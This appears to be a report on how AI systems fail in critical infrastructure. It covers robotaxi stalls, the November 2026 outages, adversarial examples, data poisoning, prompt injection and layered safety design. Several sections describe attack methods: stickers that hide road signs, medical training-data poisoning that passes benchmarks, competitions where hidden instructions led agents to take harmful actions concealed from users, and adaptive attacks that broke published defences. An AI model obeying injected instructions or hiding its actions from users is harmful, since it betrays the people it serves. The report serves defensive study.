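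A simple queue shows how quickly such a system can fall behind. Waymo refused to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car, so these numbers are only illustrative. If 20 employees each need 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 40 a minute.

| Requests per minute | Backlog after 30 minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | Almost none |
| 44 | 120 | 3 minutes |
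| 60 | 600 | 15 minutes |

Below 40 requests a minute, staff keep up apart from brief delays when several requests arrive together. Above 40, the backlog grows as long as the surge lasts. Congestion can make it grow faster. If blocked streets were harder to interpret and each answer took 45 seconds instead of 30, the backlog at 60 requests a minute would reach 1,000 after half an hour. The growth would eventually stop, because a waiting car sends no new requests, but by then much of the fleet would be standing still.

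In this example, Waymo could handle the larger surge by increasing its staff from 20 to 30 or by having cars request help a third less often. Waymo has announced a change of the second kind, an update that gives cars information about a power cut so that they can cross "more decisively". This is probably cheaper than hiring, and it still works as the fleet grows. But it also removes a human check, so a car that misjudges a dark junction is less likely to be corrected, although the check is not always reliable, since a remote employee gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin.

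The blackout was both a common-cause failure and a cascade. The fire disabled the signals, the dark signals triggered requests for help from the cars, and slow replies left cars blocking traffic. The cars all stalled for the same reason because they shared software and remote staff. Shared staff are an efficient fallback when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons, but in a blackout many cars need help at once for the same reason. Human drivers also get stuck when signals fail, but each can decide when to go without waiting for the same office to reply.

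Waymo told the city that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews, including firefighters and police. City officials said that one response took almost an hour. Waymo has since given its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. It would not say when it would have more capacity.

Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both wanted further permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. Fleet size is a sensible trigger because a thousand stalled cars can close a city's streets, rather than just being a nuisance as ten would be. Waymo said that it had set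 up its confirmation process during early deployment and was now adapting it to its current scale.

### The American outages of November 2026

In November 2026 a series of outages hit American air travel, banks, Microsoft 365 and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA). Many people suspected AI. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Trust, but prepare*, thought the most likely explanation was a "first true wave of unintended consequences" from powerful AI, although the first cause they listed was routine updates to old equipment.

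AI can have three roles in an outage. It is a direct cause if its own wrong output or breakdown starts the outage. It is an indirect cause if it works as intended but people's response to it breaks something. It is incidental if the outage would have happened without it. More robust models could prevent outages that AI causes directly, but would help much less with the others.

On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for more than four hours. Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026) reports that instability had spread across 17 of the agency's 22 en route centres, which control aircraft between airports. The stoppage disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to CNA's *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (2026).

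Three days earlier, the FAA had extended SMART, a new AI planning tool, to the whole country. The tool combines flight schedules, weather forecasts and other data to predict congestion (ABC News, *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system*, 2026). Specialists send its recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them on to controllers for consideration. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said there was "no possible way" that SMART had affected the outage (Ryan, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). He said the tool has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft.

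FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress a fuller account on 1 December, described in NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). On 21 October a technician working for L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, failed to install new communications equipment in Arkansas. The technician tried again on 13 November without realising that the main fibre-optic line had a fault, which prevented the router from being set up properly. Bedford said the technician forced the change through. This set off a flood of signals that spread through a backup copper line and overwhelmed the network, so the backup made the failure worse.

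The companies involved disagree with parts of this. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent change from copper to fibre had made worse. Hewlett Packard Enterprise says that a device it made and L3Harris installed did not fail (Burke, *L3Harris Technologies*, 2026). Duffy blames L3Harris, and his department has asked its inspector general to investigate the company (ABC News, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*, 2026).

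None of these accounts includes AI among the causes, and on the present evidence it played no part in the failure. The government has a reason to protect its new tool, SMART, but L3Harris would benefit if the fault lay elsewhere, and it hasn't named SMART as a cause. The first failed installation also came almost three weeks before SMART went nationwide.

Microsoft's outage had begun a day earlier. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a hidden defect in the version of Windows on the gateway servers that connect people to their email. Planned maintenance had removed some capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says this combination would normally be harmless, but the defect made servers freeze under heavy load. As servers froze, the service automatically redistributed traffic.

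Redistributing traffic usually keeps a service running, but it can also spread a failure. Suppose ten servers share 800 units of traffic, and all ten have a defect that freezes them if they carry more than 90 units each. With one server out for maintenance, the other nine carry about 89 each. If one more drops out, the remaining eight must carry 100 each, and they all freeze. Servers without the defect might have carried 100 easily. The shared defect is the common cause of these failures, and redistribution turns it into a cascade.

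*Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Microsoft had encountered the bug before. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reports that the outage lasted 24 hours and that the company insisted AI had not caused it. Microsoft has an interest in saying this because it sells AI, but its explanation is specific and makes sense without AI.

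Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages in the week of 16 November, and AI seems to have contributed indirectly to some of them. AI models have become very good at finding security flaws, and companies are hurrying to patch those flaws before attackers with similar tools can exploit them. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked botched patches to the outages at the banks and the NSA. The Washington Sun reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same.

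Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, retold that report under a headline that overstates the evidence. The officials in the article describe people installing too many patches at once, not an AI system breaking down. *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), from the little-known fact-checking site Crosscheck, points out that the Washington Sun relied on three anonymous sources and that JPMorgan and the NSA had publicly given other explanations.

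Six days after that fact-check, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed real-time AI security patching for recent glitches, as Betz (2026) reports in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. His statement is good evidence about his own bank but weaker evidence about the others. "AI patching" is also ambiguous. If AI only found the flaws, it was an indirect cause of the glitches, but if it also wrote or installed faulty patches, it was a more direct one.

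A rush of patches can cause outages even if each patch is as safe as before. Suppose every patch has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage. A bank that installs 100 patches in a month has about a 10% chance of at least one outage, and the chance rises to about 63% if it installs 1,000. Testing each patch less would raise the risk further. Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, according to a CNBC report that Forlini cites.

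The rush to patch may still be worthwhile. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that it is like closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall, which is plausible for old software, though new software will bring new flaws. Nobody yet knows whether the patches have prevented more disruption than they caused, because prevented attacks leave no record. Better testing of patches would help either way. The flaws the AI models found seem to have been real, and if so, making the models more robust would have made little difference.

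### When many organisations rely on the same model

Many organisations rely on the same AI model, as hospitals do with Epic's sepsis model, though none of the evidence from November points to a failure in a shared model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) raises the possibility, without measuring it, that if essential institutions depend on shared models, their failures may become correlated.

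The surge in Epic's sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic is some evidence for this, because the pandemic put the same strain on the same model in many hospitals. But copies of a model rarely all fail together, because hospitals have different patients and tune their copies locally. Local tuning probably lowers β for errors, but it doesn't protect against a breakdown at a shared supplier.

Sharing an algorithm can also do harm when nothing breaks down. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed this mathematically in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), for employers who compete for the same candidates. A shared algorithm may be more accurate than any one employer's judgement, so each employer has a reason to adopt it. Yet the employers can end up with worse hires overall, because none of them independently assesses the candidates whom the algorithm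 underrates.

Hospitals don't usually compete for patients in this way, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. But they do rely on second opinions, which lose value for a similar reason. If two scan-reading models each miss 10% of cancers and their errors are independent, only 1% of cancers are missed by both. But if half of each model's misses have a cause that makes the other model miss them too, the figure is about 5%.

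Buying the second model from another company may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even across different companies and designs. Some of this agreement may come from badly written questions that mislead every good model. Still, a hospital cannot assume that models from two suppliers will make independent errors.

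The main counterargument is that a company can also repair a shared system everywhere at once, as Waymo did with its school-bus software. Ten hospitals using ten different models would need ten separate repairs.

Sharing a model can also help people find faults sooner. Suppose a fault harms one patient in 1,000, each hospital treats 100 patients a day, and investigators need to see ten cases to recognise the pattern. If ten hospitals each have a different model with a different fault, each hospital takes about 100 days to find its own, and the faults harm 100 patients in total. If the hospitals share one model and pool their reports, they find its fault after ten days and ten harmed patients. But if they don't pool their reports, the shared fault also takes 100 days to find and harms 100 patients. The first Epic model was in use for about three years before the Michigan study appeared, even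 though hundreds of hospitals had the data to test it.

The reply is much weaker for sudden failures. All ten hospitals go down before anyone can start a repair, and the fault itself may block the fix, as CrowdStrike's customers found. Separate systems can then be safer even if each one is worse. Suppose giving up the shared model tripled each hospital's failure rate to 3% a day. About 630 patients a year would have nowhere to go, compared with 3,650 under the shared model, although the hospitals would spend three times as many days without a working system.

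Hospitals don't have to choose between these risks if they share a model but keep their own fallbacks. If each of the ten could still treat 80 of its 100 emergency patients without the model, a failure would leave 200 patients a day with nowhere to go instead of 1,000. That would work only if staff at every hospital stayed in practice and the hospitals did not all depend on the same remote helpline.

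## Can AI models be made to withstand attacks and unfamiliar inputs?

Fallbacks limit the damage when a model fails. Researchers have also tried to make models fail less often when someone attacks them or when an input is unlike anything in their training data. They have made progress, but mostly against attacks and conditions they defined in advance.

### How a tiny change can fool a model

A model that classifies images gives each possible label a score and chooses the highest. The loss is a number that measures how wrong those scores are, and training adjusts the model to make it small. If *x* is an image, *y* its correct label and *L* the loss, an attacker looks for a change δ that solves this problem:

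maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is its upper limit, usually small enough that a person would barely notice the difference. If the model labels *x* correctly but mislabels *x* + δ, then *x* + δ is an adversarial example.

Researchers often apply the limit to each number in the image separately, so an attacker can change every pixel slightly. Others limit the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A large change to a few pixels can then count the same as a small change to many.

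Images are vulnerable because they contain so many numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is stored as about 150,000 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a model's score for "stop sign" is a weighted sum of these numbers, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one number by 0.004, about the smallest step a screen can show, moves the score by only 0.00004. If all the numbers change by that amount in random directions, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.016. If an attacker chooses the directions so that every change pushes the score the same way, it moves by 6, nearly 400 times as far. In a picture made of 100 numbers, deliberate changes would move the score only ten times as far as random ones.

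Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but over short distances they often behave like one, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015). Many tiny changes to an input can therefore add up to a large change in the output if each is chosen to push it in the same direction, whereas random changes mostly cancel out. This is why a model can cope with a grainy photograph and still fail on a much smaller change that someone chose deliberately.

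Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues added a second reason in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, including faint textures that people don't notice. These patterns help on ordinary images, so a model that ignores them may become less accurate.

### Altered road signs

An attack that works on an image file may fail on a camera, which captures a sign from different distances and angles and in different light. *Rogue Signs* (2018), an early study of how altered logos and advertisements could pass for traffic signs, warned that attacks on digital images don't carry over directly to the real world.

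In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested the attacks on four popular car models. They used three published methods that hide a sign from a camera with printed stickers. Because they couldn't inspect the cars' software, they designed the stickers to fool two publicly available AI models and checked whether the cars made the same mistakes.

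Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack method and public model, 28 had no effect. The other two hid stop signs from the same car every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, but that low rate understates the risk for the one car.

One likely reason for the low rate is that three of the four cars stored signs in memory. After detecting a sign for one second, they kept it in memory for at least a minute after the researchers hid it, and cleared it only after driving past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to prevent detection every time the car checks for signs. If stickers work 90% of the time and the car makes 20 independent checks, the sign stays hidden throughout only 12% of the time.

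Memory makes fake signs more effective, because a fake needs to fool the car only once. A fake that works in 10% of looks would register at least once in 88% of drives. Real looks are not independent, so these figures exaggerate the contrast with hidden signs, but the direction is right. Wang and colleagues' tests on the cars covered only hidden signs, so their reassuring result does not extend to fake ones.

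The researchers also drove at 5 miles an hour on a sunny rooftop car park and tried each combination only three times. An attack that worked 63% of the time would have a one in 20 chance of failing all three. Taken together, the 84 failures across the 28 unsuccessful combinations are better evidence than any three alone that existing attacks seldom transfer to cars they weren't designed for. An attacker who bought the car and tuned the stickers to it might do better. But a person would still recognize an altered stop sign, so the danger is greatest where nobody is watching the road.

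### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning happens before anyone uses the model. An attacker plants false material where developers collect training data, and the model learns it along with everything else. Language models are exposed to this because developers train them on more web text than people could check.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated a data-poisoning attack on The Pile, a popular training dataset. They replaced just 0.001% of its tokens (words or pieces of words) with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to make harmful medical errors, yet they scored as well as clean models on the standard tests of medical knowledge. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes a similar result for models that received extra training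 on poisoned data.

A broad test can miss poisoning that affects only one topic. Suppose the poisoning affects one medical topic in 500, and a test has 1,000 questions spread evenly across topics. A model that gets both questions on the poisoned topic wrong loses 0.2 percentage points, which is too little to notice. Hospitals therefore can't rely on a good test score to rule out poisoning. The study shows what a given amount of misinformation would do, but it isn't evidence that anyone has poisoned a medical model in use.

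Alber and colleagues also built a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks a model's output during use. It compares the model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, but about a fifth of its alarms were false, judging by its combined accuracy score (an F1 of 85.7%). That share would be higher in a hospital where harmful statements were rarer than in the test, for the same reason that most sepsis alerts are false. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, the method runs on consumer hardware and works with any model. It can check only relationships in its database, so it may be least useful for new treatments.

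### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A language model receives both its user's request and the material it has to work on as text, and it can't always distinguish the instructions from the material. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in a document, email or web page so that the model follows them instead of the user's. This is more dangerous if the model is an agent, meaning that it can take actions such as sending messages or changing records. An agent that sorts referral letters for a clinic could, in principle, file an urgent case as routine because of instructions hidden in a letter.

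Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* In about 272,000 attempts, 464 participants tried to make 13 leading models take a harmful action without revealing it in their final answer to the user. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

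These rates are higher than a typical attacker could expect, because participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But a low rate offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 140 attempts. In the competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

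The attacks also worked across suppliers. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. The same message could therefore defeat both a hospital's main AI model and a backup from another supplier, which would be a common-cause failure.

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools aimed at AI agents. Indirect prompt injection is probably the most practical of the attacks described here, because anyone who can send an email can reach an agent that reads it.

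### Adversarial training

The most successful defence for image models is to put attacks into the training. Madry, Makelov and colleagues set out the usual form of it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018):

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

In adversarial training, a program searches for the permitted change to each training image that most increases the model's loss, a measure of its error. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on that altered image, whereas ordinary training uses the original. Because each search requires running the model several times, adversarial training can take around ten times as much computation.

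RobustBench is a public ranking that compares models' accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) with their accuracy under a standard set of strong attacks (robust accuracy). On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, the attacks may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 categories, the limit is 4 steps.

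| Test | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, 2019 | 87.0% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 76.5% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial, 2023 | 78.9% | 59.6% |

The robust ImageNet model is more accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered images because it is much larger. The newest of these figures is two years old, so the records may have risen since.

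The improvement from 0% to 74% is large and supports the argument's fourth premise, that research can reduce harm. But an attacker who can choose which image to alter needs only one of the 26% on which the model still fails. The protection is also specific to the changes used in training. A model that resists faint changes across the whole picture may still fail if someone rotates the picture or covers part of it with a sticker.

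### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, because its search may miss the worst change. Randomised smoothing does offer one. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), a program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and runs the model on all of them. The most common label becomes the answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share *p* of the copies get that label, no change smaller than this radius can alter the answer:

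*R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For *p* = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The reason is easiest to see when a flat boundary separates the images that the model labels "stop sign" from all others. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the "stop sign" side, the original must be 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 0.64. An attacker must move it at least that far to reach the boundary, where the copies split evenly. After any smaller move, most copies are still labeled "stop sign". Cohen and colleagues proved that no other shape of boundary would let the attacker succeed with a smaller change.

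| Share of copies that agree | Radius for σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 1.16 |
| 99.9% | 1.55 |

Testers have to estimate *p* from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 copies agree, they can be 95% confident only that *p* is above about 0.883, which reduces the radius to 0.60. Labelling one picture also takes 1,000 runs of the model, which may be acceptable for an X-ray but not for a car's camera.

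The radius of 0.64 is a small straight-line distance. Spread evenly over the image's 150,000 numbers, it lets each number change by less than half the smallest colour step a screen can show. A sticker that covers 10 by 10 pixels and shifts each colour value by half its range moves the image by 8.7, far outside the guarantee. The proof is sound, but it covers few of the attacks someone could carry out on a road.

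More noise gives a larger radius but hides detail the model needs. With σ at 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet model was right on 67% of unaltered images, and the researchers could guarantee a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49%. With σ at 1, it was right on only 44% of unaltered images.

### Varied data and unfamiliar inputs

Most unfamiliar inputs come from the weather, new equipment or a new kind of patient, not from an attacker. Developers can prepare a model for some of them by training it on more varied data, such as images from several hospitals or copies of images with added blur, noise and fog.

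Geirhos and colleagues found in *Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that networks trained on one kind of distorted image beat people at recognising objects under that distortion, but did very badly on other kinds, which people handled far better. Developers therefore can't expect a model trained on a few kinds of distortion to cope with all of them.

Training on larger and more varied data has done better. In 2021 OpenAI trained its image model CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Ordinary models lost much of their accuracy on new versions of ImageNet, such as sketches of the same objects, and CLIP reduced that loss by up to 75%. Hospitals and utilities usually can't collect data on that scale, but pooling records sometimes helps, as it did for the sepsis models that researchers moved between intensive-care units.

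The alternative is to detect unfamiliar inputs and have the model abstain, so that a person or a simpler system takes over. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vehicle-safety standard ISO 21448 already emphasises this. Designers should define the conditions the system is built for, known as its operating envelope, and the system should detect when it is outside them and switch to a safe fallback.

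A model's own confidence is an unreliable sign of whether an input is familiar. A classifier whose only labels are pneumonia and healthy lungs has to divide 100% between them, even when the X-ray shows a broken rib. Better methods measure how far an input lies from the training data, or train several models and check whether their outputs differ. These methods can also fail in surprising ways. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how typical an image was. The models rated pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, as more typical than the photographs.

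Even an imperfect detector can be useful. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, of which 100 are unfamiliar. The model gets half of the unfamiliar scans wrong and 2% of the familiar ones. A detector flags 90% of the unfamiliar scans and mistakenly flags 5% of the familiar ones.

| | Without abstention | With abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Scans left to the model | 10,000 | 9,415 |
| Errors on unfamiliar scans | 50 | 5 |
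| Errors on familiar scans | 198 | 188 |
| Total errors by the model | 248 | 193 |
| Scans sent to a radiologist | 0 | 585 |

Errors on unfamiliar scans fall by 90%, but total errors fall by only 22%, because most errors were on familiar scans. To catch these errors, radiologists have to read the 585 scans that the detector flags, including 495 familiar scans flagged by mistake. The detector helps more during a sudden change, such as the start of a pandemic, when far more inputs are unfamiliar, though radiologists would then have far more scans to read. It does little against an attacker who makes an input look normal, for example by feeding a grid false readings that all agree with each other.

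### Why so many defences failed

An attack on a new defence can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower it. Methods that provide a guarantee, such as randomised smoothing, give a lower limit.

Many published defences looked strong because their inventors had tested them against attacks designed for other models. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one conference. Seven disrupted the information that attacks used to search for errors but left the errors in place. The researchers changed how they searched and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defences.

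The pattern has repeated with language models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, cite a 2025 study of twelve popular defences in which attack success rates rose from nearly 0% to over 90% once the attacks could adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) explains that a fixed test tries each injection only as written, whereas a real attacker can revise it until it works.

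Incentives probably also contribute. Researchers often test defences they invented themselves, and a failed attack makes for a better paper than a successful one. Some researchers now resist this incentive. *RAISED* (2026) describes a defence that its developers also tested with an adaptive attack. The attack mostly failed, but they did not count this in the defence's favour, because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

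Training AI agents on more attack examples doesn't necessarily make them more secure. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports that training on more examples left some agents easier to hijack, because many of the examples repeated the same attack. Similarly, driverless cars that keep passing the same few road closures can record many examples but little new information.

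In *SoK*, a review from Australia's national science agency, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) note that researchers often assume they can inspect a model and test it in a controlled environment. But infrastructure operators tend to have a supplier's closed model, equipment that must run continuously and little time for testing. A utility that buys a finished model can't retrain it adversarially, so it depends on the supplier to do so and to report the results honestly.

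### The cost in accuracy, and the effect of size

Robust models are usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs because they can't rely on the faint patterns that attackers exploit. The best ordinary models classify nearly 100% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93.7% for the robust model of 2024.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. If an ordinary model gets every unaltered image right and every attacked image wrong, the robust model makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 8% of inputs are attacks. Few hospitals or carmakers face attacks that often. But if each successful attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold would fall below 0.1%. Adversarial training therefore makes more sense for a system that guards against fraud or intrusion than for one that reads scans inside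 a hospital.

The trade-off may not be permanent. Yang and colleagues showed in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that images from different categories in standard datasets lie further apart than the permitted changes can reach. A model could therefore, in principle, be both accurate and robust on them, and the gap in clean accuracy has narrowed. Protecting language agents can also reduce their performance. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes a safeguard for groups of agents that stopped every injection in one test. In another, the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than with a separate safeguard on each agent.

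Adversarially trained image models become more robust as they get larger, but the gains are slowing. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the 2024 model, estimated in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off at about 90%, and that even getting close to that would take an impractical amount of computing. People also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some of the changes had made the picture unrecognisable. Part of the gap between the models and perfect accuracy is therefore due to a flaw in the test.

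A language model's size alone explains little about its resistance to attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance to prompt injection, and because they tested just 13 models, the link could easily have been due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attackers succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. Training seems to matter more. In a set of previously successful attacks, 16% worked against Google's next model, Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

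Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that by autumn 2026, recent Gemini models and some Claude models fell for less than 1% of the attacks people devised in the competition. But when they used AI to search for new injections, every model they tested was still vulnerable, and resistance dropped sharply as the attacking AI became more capable. They switched off Gemini's external protections and used harmless actions as targets, so they measured the models' weakness rather than the danger of the finished products. Their result still suggests that defenders can't just wait for better models, because attackers will have them too.

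### Attackers who use AI against ordinary software

Criminals can also use AI to attack software that contains no AI. On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published a report on such attacks, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's analysts believe one operation was the first in which AI ran every stage without a person.

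The hackers used a system that Google calls exploit_agent. When a software company releases a security update, the system compares the old and new code to infer which flaw the update repairs. It then writes an attack on that flaw and launches it against computers that don't have the update yet. Stolen data on the hackers' server shows that they got into some systems, mainly French websites in media, entertainment and education. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not say how many attacks succeeded.

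AI tools for writing attacks are still crude. They leave traces that security teams can recognise, and many of the attacks they produce don't work. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, repaired two flaws. Hundreds of supposed attacks appeared within days, most of them useless and probably AI-generated.

Google also counted 22 zero-days in August, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. The monthly average was 11 earlier in 2026 and eight in 2025. AI's skill at finding flaws may partly explain the rise, but exploit_agent doesn't, because it works from published updates. Better detection could also have raised the count.

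Speed is the clearer danger. Suppose a utility takes 30 days to install an update. If attackers need 20 days to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes, the utility is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that attackers mostly "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale.

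Making AI models more robust would not fix flaws in ordinary software. A hospital that removed every AI model would be just as exposed to attacks on those flaws. VandeHei and Allen describe hackers spoiling millions of dollars' worth of food by attacking supermarket refrigerators across Europe, and refrigerators can be vulnerable even if they don't use AI. The usual remedies are finding flaws before attackers do, replacing old equipment and keeping critical machines off the internet.

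One incident can still combine both kinds of attack. An attacker could use AI to write convincing false manuals for an AI assistant in a grid control room to read. Thapa and colleagues imagine a similar combination. The defences can also conflict. The hypothetical utility could cut its exposure from 29 days to four by installing updates within five days, but hurried updates appear to have caused some of November's bank outages. The utility would need to test updates faster rather than skip testing.

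## Can a safe system be built around an AI that sometimes fails?

A twin-engine airliner can land after losing an engine, so neither engine has to be perfect. Safety engineers apply the same principle to railways and nuclear power stations, where a component may be unreliable as long as the rest of the system contains its failures. The principle suits AI because better training has reduced models' errors without eliminating them.

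Engineers usually justify their trust in a critical part by understanding how it works inside, but nobody yet understands large neural networks well enough to do this. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) therefore propose trusting the AI as little as possible and guarding it with simpler parts that engineers can check thoroughly. Other researchers try to make the model itself trustworthy. Many systems need some of both, because a guard may need AI of its own to see what is around it.

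### The layers of protection

Suppose a hospital wants a driverless cart to carry medicines between two buildings, with an AI doing the steering.

The hospital would start by setting the cart's operating envelope, the conditions in which it is allowed to run. It might run the cart only on a fenced path, above freezing, and at no more than 1.5 metres a second, a brisk walking pace. The fence would remove most of the hazards the AI would otherwise have to handle. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly point out that a shuttle bus with its own track would not need sophisticated AI to interpret traffic. But a narrow envelope makes the cart less useful, and the cart still has to detect when it has left the envelope. It can use a thermometer to detect frost, but no instrument measures whether a scene is unusual.

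Next comes a runtime monitor, which checks the AI's commands before the wheels respond. The monitor can be far simpler than the AI because it doesn't have to find the way to the pharmacy. It only has to confirm that the cart can still stop in time. If the cart moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then brakes at rate *a*, it needs this much room:

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*

At 1.5 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1 metre per second squared, the stopping distance is 0.3 metres before braking starts plus 1.125 metres while braking, or about 1.4 metres. The monitor has to trigger the brakes before any object on the path comes closer than that.

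When the monitor detects a problem, a backup controller takes over. The cart's backup might only brake in a straight line. Engineers can prove how such a simple controller will behave throughout the envelope, which they can't do for the AI. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an AI flies a drone within a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system checks the drone's position, and an ordinary guidance system turns it back at the edge. Neither contains AI, so the AI's mistakes can't take the drone out of bounds, provided the monitor triggers the backup while the drone still has room to turn.

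The monitor can fail too, so engineers add backups that work on different principles. If fog blinds the cart's laser scanner, it will probably blind a second scanner of the same type, but a bumper switch that cuts the motor on contact will still work. Nuclear power stations usually have three such systems. One runs the plant from day to day, another nudges it back if it drifts towards a limit, and a third shuts it down. Only the shutdown system has to meet the highest standard of proof. The middle system is still worthwhile because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

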